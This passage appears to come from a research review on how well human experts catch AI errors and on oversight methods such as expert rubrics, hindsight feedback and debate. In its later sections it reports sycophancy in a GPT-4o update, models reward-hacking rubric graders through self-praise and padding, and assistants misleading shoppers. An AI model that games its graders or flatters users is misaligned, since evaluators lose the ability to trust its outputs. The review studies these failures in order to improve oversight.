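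A follow-up study suggests why experience might not help much. Ten more programmers, nine of whom had over five years of experience, thought aloud as they judged five assertions each. A common method was to compare the assertion with the function's description, clause by clause. This works when the assertion leaves out a requirement, but it can fail when every clause looks right and the code behaves differently. In 18 of the 29 cases where people decided that an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an example that broke it. But in 14 of those 18, another method had already made them suspicious and they used the example to confirm it, so they may never test an error this way if nothing else makes them suspect it.

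Experienced programmers report being more careful with AI-generated code. In a survey of 116 people, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that years of experience correlated positively with how closely people said they read the code (0.27) and negatively with their willingness to accept it because it looked right (−0.26). Both correlations are modest, each accounting for about 7% of the variation between people. In another survey, *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), non-developers, novices and professionals had broadly similar opinions of the quality of AI code. Neither survey tested whether respondents could find bugs.

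In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) showed 173 programmers AI-written JavaScript solutions with or without AI-written comments, then compared the programmers' submissions with the AI's suggestions. The comments affected how much of the AI's code the programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise. This suggests that presentation influences skilled programmers too, but adopting a suggestion is a mistake only if the suggestion is wrong.

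### Years of practice in pathology

Experience does seem to matter in a study of pathologists. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, recruited 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, and verified their jobs. Participants reported their years of experience in four bands, from under five years to over fifteen. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with predictions from an image-recognition model. About half of the predictions were highly accurate and the rest contained substantial errors. The errors were real mistakes the model made on unfamiliar images, not the result of approval training or instructions to mislead.

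Rosbach and colleagues scored reliance from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average was 0.51. Reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience, which implies a difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced bands. An earlier study they cite also found that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a computer system disagreed with them.

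Lower reliance does not necessarily mean better detection, because the 0.06 figure covers all the predictions, good and bad. A person who discounts them all equally will avoid some errors but also miss some corrections. The model's help improved accuracy on average, so ignoring it meant losing some of that improvement. The estimate for the least experienced band is also uncertain, since only two people had worked for less than five years, compared with 15 who had worked for more than fifteen.

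The researchers counted how often wrong advice did harm, using a clinical threshold of whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of the sample. In 38 of 560 judgements (about 7%), a participant who had been on the correct side of the threshold moved to the wrong side when the model was also wrong. In 29 others, correct advice fixed an initial mistake. The 7% understates the danger of any one wrong prediction, because the 560 judgements include every case in which the model was right. But no group repeated the task without the model, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation between a person's two estimates. With so few cases, it would be hard to tell whether the most experienced participants were less prone to this error.

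Time pressure increased reliance on the model from 0.48 to 0.54, about as much as one additional band of experience reduced it. An experienced pathologist with a ten-second limit might therefore rely on the model about as much as a somewhat less experienced colleague with no time limit.

### Practice with and without feedback

Experience judging AI answers might help even when subject knowledge does not. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people a little of this experience and varied what they could learn from it. Participants first answered a set of reasoning questions alone, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer.

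In one of the four experiments, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant had given confidently. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did. The table gives the share who accepted the model's wrong answer in the fifth conversation.

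| Model's record in the first four conversations | Participants with feedback | Participants without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Always right | 67% | 38% |

People who had four conversations with a model that was always wrong, and who received no feedback, gained no detectable protection against misleading answers. This is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's point that experience builds skill only if people can learn from the results.

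Feedback helped people who had used an unreliable model, but those who had used a reliable one accepted the wrong answer more often with feedback than without it. Participants seem to have learned how much to trust the model rather than how to recognise a bad argument. As models improve, this kind of experience could make evaluators worse at catching errors, because a long run of correct answers would make them less alert to the rare convincing mistake. Five conversations are far too few to show what years of practice would do, and people who study the errors they missed might learn more than those who only see the right answer.

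### General reasoning ability

Mizrak and colleagues found that stronger reasoners caught more of an AI's workplace errors. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports something similar from three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which invite a quick but wrong answer. The researchers controlled whether the AI assistant was right. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with working alone. People with lower fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, were more likely to adopt the assistant's answers with little scrutiny.

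On these puzzles, however, reasoning ability is almost the same as expertise in the subject. Someone who is good at them can work out the answer and see that the assistant is wrong. The result is weaker evidence of how well a strong reasoner would judge a claim about medieval history or drug interactions.

News headlines test that case better, because reasoning alone rarely settles whether an event happened. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) reports an experiment in which an AI system gave deceptive verdicts on whether headlines were true. Earlier research had linked higher cognitive reflection scores to better recognition of misinformation, but here the scores made no significant difference to the effect of the deceptive verdicts, whether or not the system explained them. The researchers suggest that presenting the system as a fact-checker may have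 overridden people's own reflection.

Willingness to think hard may matter separately from ability. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored lower on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, also relied on the assistant more. Jones and colleagues found that people with high scores resisted persuasion best. An evaluator could have a doctorate but little inclination to check answers, or the reverse.

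### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have had experts and non-experts judge the same model's answers from before and after approval training.

The study by Hosking and colleagues comes closest to testing whether experts detect such answers. Crowd workers and "experts" both judged outputs from five models, one of which, Llama 2 13B Chat, was trained with RLHF. It sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of rated quality, and the researchers treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. But the others were different models, not earlier versions of Llama 2, and the published expert error rates combine all five. These results also can't stand in for the second group of evaluators that Wen and colleagues lacked, because the two studies looked at different kinds of error.

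The missing study would also have to be large. If about half of the wrong answers get past evaluators, and training raises the non-experts' false positive rate by ten points more than the experts', researchers would need roughly 800 verdicts on wrong answers from each group for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is about 3,200 verdicts in total, and they would need more if a few people supplied many of them. With 100 verdicts from each group for each version, roughly what Wen and colleagues had for each false positive rate, a study could reliably detect only a difference of about 28 points or more, which is larger than the rise they measured in any of their three setups.

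## How specialists handle wrong AI answers in their own fields

Researchers have asked physicians, mathematicians, teachers and legal examiners to check AI output in their own fields. These studies measure how many errors qualified people catch. They do not isolate the effect of training on human approval, because none compares a model's answers from before and after that training.

### Physicians and cited evidence

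Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians who assess skin conditions as part of their work. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system built for the study. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages, and a language model then chooses an answer and cites the passages it used. The physician marked each passage as supporting CORA's answer or not, then kept or changed their own answer.

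The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts imply that they would have reached 87.5% by copying CORA every time.

The physicians did much worse when CORA was wrong. Those who started with the right answer kept it in 31 of 48 decisions (64.6%). In the other 44 decisions, the physician started with a wrong answer and never reached the right one. Overall, the physicians finished with the right answer in about a third of the 92 decisions with wrong advice. Some of the other 61 final answers may have differed from CORA's, so the false positive rate was at most 66%.

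Much depended on whether the physician thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw support gave up their own answer at fairly similar rates whether CORA was right (77%) or wrong (65%). Those who saw none rejected almost all the wrong advice, but also two thirds of the right advice.

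Relying on the citations was generally sensible. Three physicians rated the passages for 192 of the questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of them saw support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. That works out to about 24 wrong answers, of which about 11 seemed to have support. Checking citations in this way would expose only about half of the errors. If a developer trained the system on these physicians' approval, more of the remaining errors would probably be ones that seem to have support.

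A cited passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. Chanda and colleagues suspect that the physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing. They warn that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes a wrong answer look verifiable.

The evidence for this is thin, however. The most striking figure comes from 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not randomise which answers seemed to have support. A physician who was unsure of an answer might have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so that answer may already have persuaded some of them. The official exam key may also contain a few wrong or outdated answers, and those questions would be especially likely to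 be among the ones where a textbook passage seems to support a "wrong" answer.

Other experiments make a causal effect more plausible. Chanda and colleagues cite one in which citations, even ones the researchers had picked at random, raised people's stated trust in a model's answers, though these people were not specialists. They also cite a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026), in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy despite their training in AI literacy. Those suggestions showed no evidence, so physicians do not always become wary when citations are missing.

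Experience made no obvious difference to the benefit. The group included three residents and 20 specialists with at least ten years of practice after residency, and average accuracy improved at every level of experience. But most of CORA's advice was right, so this result does not show whether senior physicians resisted wrong advice better than junior ones. The study was probably too small to settle that, because it had only 48 decisions in which a physician was right and CORA was wrong. The two physicians in their first year after residency would have accounted for about two of them.

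### Mathematicians refereeing AI proofs

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave their evaluators much more time. They collected ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, and ran four AI systems on them. One system returned no answer to one problem, which left 39 attempted proofs. In June 2026, 30 specialists refereed these over two days at Harvard, as in a double-blind journal review. Each proof had two or three referees, who gave most weight to correctness.

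The editors then settled on a verdict for each proof. They rated 5 as essentially flawless and 12 as needing minor revisions, which still counted as a pass. They sent 3 back for major revisions and rejected 19.

The referees often found proofs that gave routine steps in great detail but little detail on the hardest ones. The system might write that a crucial claim followed from "standard arguments", or cite a paper that did not contain it. Approval training would favour this pattern if evaluators checked the easy steps and took the hard ones on trust. A simpler explanation is that a system can write out in full only the steps it can prove.

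Anyone who looked up the source could easily expose some of these errors. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had contributed the problem. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

Another error took more specialised knowledge to detect. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was asked to prove that a certain random process can settle into at most one long-run pattern. Its proof required a property to hold at every point, but the result it cited guarantees the property only at almost every point, which allows for rare exceptions. This step was labelled as the key one in the proof. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors wrote that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate". This is a reasonable expert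 opinion, but nobody tested it by giving the proof to non-experts.

In the third example, a system built by a team based mainly in Zurich wrote that a fact about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence in algebra) was already in the literature. One of its citations proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but they spent a long time working out how someone might prove it, and debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions. An evaluator with less time could easily have accepted the claim, since it sounded right to specialists.

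Correct proofs could also be hard to check, so difficulty of checking is a poor guide to whether a proof is wrong. One referee rated a proof essentially flawless technically but found its arguments so tangled and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

### Whether referees find the same errors

The referees' reports are also the answer key, so an error that every referee missed would not appear in the results. One way to estimate how many errors they all missed is to check how often they independently found the same ones.

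Comparing the errors two referees find gives an estimate of how many they both missed. Suppose each finds 10 errors in a set of proofs. If 8 of these are the same, they have found 12 different errors. A standard estimate of the total is 10 × 10 ÷ 8 = 12.5, so they have missed almost none. If only 4 are the same, they have found 16 of an estimated 25, which leaves about 9 undiscovered. The method assumes that the referees work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. Errors that fool most specialists break the second assumption, and the true total would then be higher than the estimate.

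Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, came close to supplying the figures for such a calculation. They turned the First Proof reports into a test for software that looks for errors in proofs. They discarded one AI system's proofs because these had so many errors. From the rest, they kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, either that the proof was essentially flawless or that it needed at least major revisions. This left 16 proofs, 3 correct and 13 flawed. A language model then merged the referees' comments into a list of 24 distinct errors and noted which referees had raised each one. Barkallah and colleagues mention that several referees reported the same errors, but not how often this happened.

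The referees may not have passed any proof that the editors judged seriously flawed. If the discarded system was the one with the most rejections, the editors had found serious flaws in exactly 13 of the remaining proofs, and the filter would have removed none of them. The referees agreed less often that a good proof needed no changes, since only three of the five proofs that the editors called essentially flawless survived the filter.

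Specialists can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Two referees of a proof about operator algebras both asked for major revisions. One thought an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite it, while the other pointed out a missing ingredient in a definition and a series of unjustified calculations.

Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement between graders in *IMProofBench*, a benchmark of 77 research-level mathematics problems. The mathematician who wrote a problem normally grades the AI answers to it from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). To check how reliable the grades were, the researchers had several people grade answers to 18 of the problems, which gave 144 comparisons between pairs of graders.

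| What the graders judged | How often two graders agreed |
|---|---|
| Overall grade, exactly the same | 56.2% |
| Overall grade, within one point | 89.6% |
| Whether the final result was correct | 93.7% |
| Whether the answer invented facts or references | 74.4% |
| Whether the answer had a conceptual error | 74.0% |
| Whether the answer had a calculation error | 70.4% |
| Whether the answer used incorrect logic | 66.7% |

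Two graders tossing coins to answer a yes-or-no question would agree half the time, so 66.7% agreement is modest. Cohen's kappa for the overall grade was 0.40, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mathematicians usually agreed on whether an answer reached the right result, but they often disagreed about whether its reasoning was faulty. This disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants to train a model on experts' explanations of what went wrong.

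Some of the disagreement came from false alarms. The researchers found that a second person grading a solution sometimes marked it incorrect because they did not know that a result it cited existed and applied. The problem's author is less likely to make this mistake. Judging an AI proof can therefore depend on knowing a narrow part of the literature, even for professional mathematicians.

Schmitt and colleagues also report that a flawed answer typically contained just one false claim or extra assumption that made the problem much easier. The models often stated it confidently as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same shortcut, so a user who compared their answers might mistake the agreement for confirmation. The researchers found no evidence that the models had detected the mistakes and presented the arguments anyway.

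### Teachers and planted errors

First Proof cannot show what share of errors the referees caught, because their own verdicts decided which proofs were wrong. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) could calculate a catch rate in *EduPanel* because they planted the errors themselves. Their AI system, EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, pacing and use of examples. Twelve people with teaching experience and at least an undergraduate degree first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

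The researchers changed some of EduPanel's scores by at least two points. The experts knew that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. After the researchers dropped unsuitable cases, 26 planted errors remained. They counted an error as caught if the expert rated their agreement 1 or 2 on a five-point scale.

| Score shown to the experts | Share that the experts disagreed with |
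|---|---|
| Planted error, all sizes | 44% |
| Planted error, two points off | 29% |
| Planted error, three points off | 41% |
| Planted error, four points off | 55% |
| Correct score | 10% |

The experts missed nearly half of the four-point errors, which turn the lowest score on this scale into the highest or the reverse. The catch rate may understate how much they doubted the planted errors, because a neutral rating of 3 counted as a miss. Their agreement averaged 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores.

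The experts seldom changed their own scores. They revised 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Only about a sixth of the revisions after planted errors moved towards the false score, or about 11 of 312 ratings. The experts therefore rarely adopted a wrong score, even when they didn't object to it. An organisation that recorded only their final scores would have seen little harm from the planted errors, but one that asked them to approve or reject the AI's scores would have let more than half of the errors through.

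There are good reasons not to treat 44% as a typical rate for specialists. The researchers removed planted errors that an expert could detect only with knowledge from outside the video, so the test measured attention and judgement more than subject knowledge. Scoring a video is also partly a matter of opinion. The experts' first scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. One researcher set the correct scores after reading the experts' ratings and EduPanel's comments, but when Dong and colleagues used the experts' consensus instead, the experts were almost equally able to tell planted errors from correct scores.

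The experts knew about teaching but lacked the subject knowledge to catch a factual error in one video. The narrator placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but cells copy their DNA before the division begins. EduPanel flagged the mistake. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough biology to judge it.

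### Legal examiners

Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts, selects its members by examination. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the exam to three language models: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and a written part in which candidates have two hours to analyse a case and draft a judgment. The official examining committee marked the models' work under the same rules as human candidates' work.

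The models scored satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. Karp and colleagues list weaknesses such as invented content, incorrect citations of legal provisions and poor argument. They also had language models grade the written judgments, and these grades often differed from the committee's. The models had done fairly well in the researchers' preliminary tests on five earlier exams, so a developer relying on those tests would have expected a better result.

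The committee clearly graded strictly, but the researchers used its verdict as the standard for assessing the automated grades, so the study cannot show how many errors the committee missed. The study also compared the experts only with software, not with human graders who had less legal training, so it does not show whether an ordinary lawyer would have made the same judgments.

### What made errors catchable

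These studies differ in so many ways that their catch rates are not directly comparable, but the differences suggest which conditions help specialists most.

The most obvious difference is time. Chanda and colleagues estimated that the whole session would take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question for a physician to answer, read up to five cited passages, rate each one and reconsider. Wen and colleagues gave their readers three minutes. The mathematicians had two days for at most four proofs each, none longer than 12 pages. They could follow a doubtful claim until they knew whether it held, which is how they found that the "known" fact about matroids had no proof in the literature.

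Access to sources mattered in a similar way. CORA's physicians saw only the passages that the system had chosen, with relevant sentences highlighted, and were told not to consult textbooks or colleagues. They could check whether a passage fitted the answer, but not whether another page of the same textbook contradicted it. The mathematicians could compare a proof with published papers and with the human solution. But full access is not enough on its own. The teachers had the complete videos and still missed more than half of the planted errors, although the researchers had checked that each one was detectable from the video.

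In both the dermatology and teaching studies, the experts gave their own answers before seeing the AI's. This seems to make people slower to adopt the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Teachers rarely adopted a false score, but they also left most of their own scores unchanged when the AI's was correct. As with Gozel's AI judges, answering first did not help when that first answer was wrong. The physicians corrected none of the 44 decisions in which they and CORA were both wrong. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so it is unknown how much of the experts' resistance came from answering first.

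Expectations may also have played a part. The referees knew they were reading AI proofs, and more than half of those proofs had serious flaws. CORA was wrong in only one of eight decisions, and the physicians' invitations did not mention that some of its answers would be wrong. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, however, a reliable model made people less vigilant only when they received feedback, and the physicians received none.

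The kind of evidence attached to a wrong answer probably matters more than the amount. Invented evidence was easier to expose than real evidence that did not fit the claim, as in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues. Anyone who opened Guth's paper could see that the quoted theorem was missing. CORA's passages were real, and so was the theorem that held only at almost every point. To reject those, an evaluator had to know exactly what the answer required and notice that the source did not establish it. The mathematicians did this with time and the literature at hand, while the physicians, who had neither, mostly accepted the wrong answers.

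## Whether expert feedback or assisted checking prevents the problem

Developers could ask specialists to provide the feedback or to approve models before release. As the worked example showed, training on expert approval should leave fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder for everyone to notice. Developers could also help evaluators, for instance by showing them the consequences of an answer or an argument against it.

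### Expert testers and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added, among other changes, a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

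The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with other users'. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, worried about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. Despite the testers' vague unease, the company released the update because users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

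These testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, so their expertise was in judging models rather than in fields such as medicine or law. The episode suggests that people with this experience can notice a problem that users' approval hides, but it is a single case reported by OpenAI itself. The company does not report how many testers felt uneasy, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If they feel uneasy about every update, their unease does little to help identify the bad ones.

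OpenAI also did not use the testers' opinions in the reward. A reviewer at the end of training can only accept or reject a whole model, which does little to remove individual errors. But the model then has little opportunity to learn answers that exploit the reviewer's blind spots. If OpenAI used the testers' verdicts as a reward, the verdicts would influence the model more but would be less useful as an independent check. OpenAI instead promised to give them more weight in release decisions, and to block a launch because of them even when A/B tests look good.

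### Criteria written by experts

Experts cannot judge every answer that a model writes during training, but they can write down what a good answer needs. A rubric is a list of such criteria for one question. A language model acting as grader checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the grader thinks that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

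HealthBench is a set of 5,000 conversations about health with rubrics written by physicians. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used several kinds of reward to train a small model on about 3,500 of these conversations, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the training reward | Score on the test conversations |
|---|---|
| Grader's overall rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
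| Grader's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did much better than plain ratings. A model with a good answer to work from wrote rubrics that were about as useful, so experts' knowledge may matter more than having experts write each criterion. But these scores can't show whether the trained models had learned to exploit the grader. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both during training and in the paper's main tests, so an answer that it wrongly scored highly in training would probably score highly in the tests too.

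Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used other graders to look for this exploitation. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as grader. At regular intervals, they had three more capable models check whether the answers met the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as false only if all three rejected it.

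| Training grader | False share of new credits, medicine | False share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures are shares of the credits that the grader gave, not false positive rates. Both graders credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred claims that the answers never stated, and accepted related ideas in place of the right ones. On HealthBench, which was not used in this training, the medical model trained with the weaker grader improved at first and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

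A better grader therefore helps a good deal, but it can only apply the criteria it has. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three capable models to compare the starting model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the stronger grader. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when they were not. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

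The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these model-generated rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% penalised faults. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench were better balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%, but still heavily favoured inclusion. It is easier to list the facts that an answer should mention than all the ways in which it could mislead. Rubrics can apply a physician's knowledge millions of times, but the physician has to foresee errors that they might otherwise notice only when reading a finished answer.

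Training can raise a model's score on some physician-written criteria while lowering it on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this result for two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set covers the details of each case, and the other covers whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, such as by stating an emergency referral clearly. After training on other medical rubrics, a small model's score on the detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the main decisions fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria for the main decision, one of which required it not to bury the referral in a long text.

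The paper attributes the fall to the reward formula adding points together, which lets a model that misses the vital decision recover the points with easy advice, such as a reminder to drink water. The researchers then grouped related criteria, gave credit only if an answer met the whole group, and added a condition that could void the credit. With these changes, the main-decision score recovered to 36.8 and the detailed score rose to 35.0. The untrained model still did better on the main decisions, partly because it gave cautious answers that left out most of the details. A language model scored the answers, so clinicians might see a smaller or larger fall.

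Correcting for length would not have been enough, because shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not change the main-decision score. Length does distort comparisons between models, however. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, corrects for length by deducting points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adding points to shorter ones. On the harder part of HealthBench, the report's average answer lengths imply that KMed-31B led GPT-5.6-sol by about 3 points before the correction. It trailed by 16 points afterwards.

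An expert's preferences could be as exploitable as a grader's. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a grader known biases, such as a bonus for particular words or for self-praise. Models learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. Training with an unbiased grader raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the grader that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Self-praise also appears when no one has planted a bias. Mahmoud and colleagues note that *AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on training models to follow instructions, found models writing long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader.

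In the runs by Wang and colleagues, models learned a habit sooner if the favoured feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. If this holds for people, a specialist's preference for correct technical vocabulary would be easy for models to exploit, because good answers usually do contain such vocabulary. However, six runs are too few to be sure of the pattern, and no specialists took part. The rubric experiments also used models to judge the trained models' answers, so it is unknown whether physicians would miss more of the remaining errors.

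### Judging after the consequences

OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in the April update, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum. A developer could instead wait to collect ratings until people know how the advice turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a quicker version, in which a language model simulates the outcome and the evaluator sees it before giving a rating. They used a shop similar to the one in the shopping-assistant experiment described earlier, which Liang and Hu also led.

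In a simplified form of their notation, the two kinds of feedback are

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)].$$

The facts are $s$, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The customer's state of mind after the conversation is $z$, and $U(s,z)$ is how well things go for the customer, given the facts and what they decide to buy. In immediate feedback, the customer estimates the facts from a belief $b$, which the assistant can influence. In hindsight feedback, the facts come from a simulator, $P$, that doesn't take the conversation as input. A false claim about the television raises the immediate rating because the customer believes it. The claim can't change the simulator's output, but it may lead the customer to buy the wrong product, which lowers the hindsight rating.

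Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop in ten scenarios. Half used a model trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Each person needed a product with a certain feature, asked the chatbot about the options, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. After learning whether the product had the feature, buyers could return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

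| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

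The first ratings were almost identical, so a test of immediate satisfaction, like the one OpenAI ran on its update, could not have told these models apart. Customers needed no special knowledge of the products to discover the difference, because they later learned the fact they had been missing. Expertise could not give the evaluators who saw only part of what happened the facts they lacked.

Outcomes were easy to simulate in the shop because the simulator could look up every product's features in a table. In most subjects, someone has to know how things would turn out. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulation give the assistant no incentive to mislead, since the assistant cannot influence those mistakes. They are right, but training would still reward answers that fit the mistakes. If the simulator wrongly treats a drug as safe, recommending the drug will earn good hindsight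 ratings. If a program fails only on very large numbers, the simulation will miss the failure unless it happens to include such a number. A language model also supplied the training feedback, and people only tested the trained assistant.

### Debate between two advisers

An evaluator who cannot check an answer might still recognise the better of two arguments about it. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person or a weaker model chooses between them. The best-known support for this idea comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), in which the debaters could read a story that the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. These judges had a lot to gain from debate because the debaters could quote evidence that was otherwise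 hidden from them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technical developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and 507 people without expertise in the topics served as judges across five experiments. Each judge chose a statement, read the arguments and chose again. In the consultancy experiment, each judge had only one adviser and could ask questions. The published percentages imply the following counts.

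| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the arguments | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Consultancy led people to abandon right answers (44%) about as often as wrong ones (41%). It also raised confidence the most. Debate corrected 35% of the people who started out wrong and misled only 11% of those who started out right. Ordinary feedback resembles consultancy because the evaluator usually reads one case for an answer and nobody argues against it.

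The difference is encouraging, but the experiment does not show that debate makes people reliable. An accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is consistent with guessing. The debate group also started lower, which gave it more room to improve. Accuracy changed by about 19 points more under debate than under consultancy, with a standard error of about 9 points. Among people who began with a false belief about the general topic, the share who were right rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong.

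Carro and colleagues got their highest accuracy, 65.3%, by combining judgements. They sorted 216 judges who had read debates into 72 groups of three and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. Before the debates, the groups had been right 45.8% of the time. The groups existed only in the analysis, which used judgements people gave before discussing the debate with anyone. Voting, like averaging, doesn't correct errors that the judges share. In one of the experiments, people then discussed the debate with one another, and their accuracy stayed at about 62–63% while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

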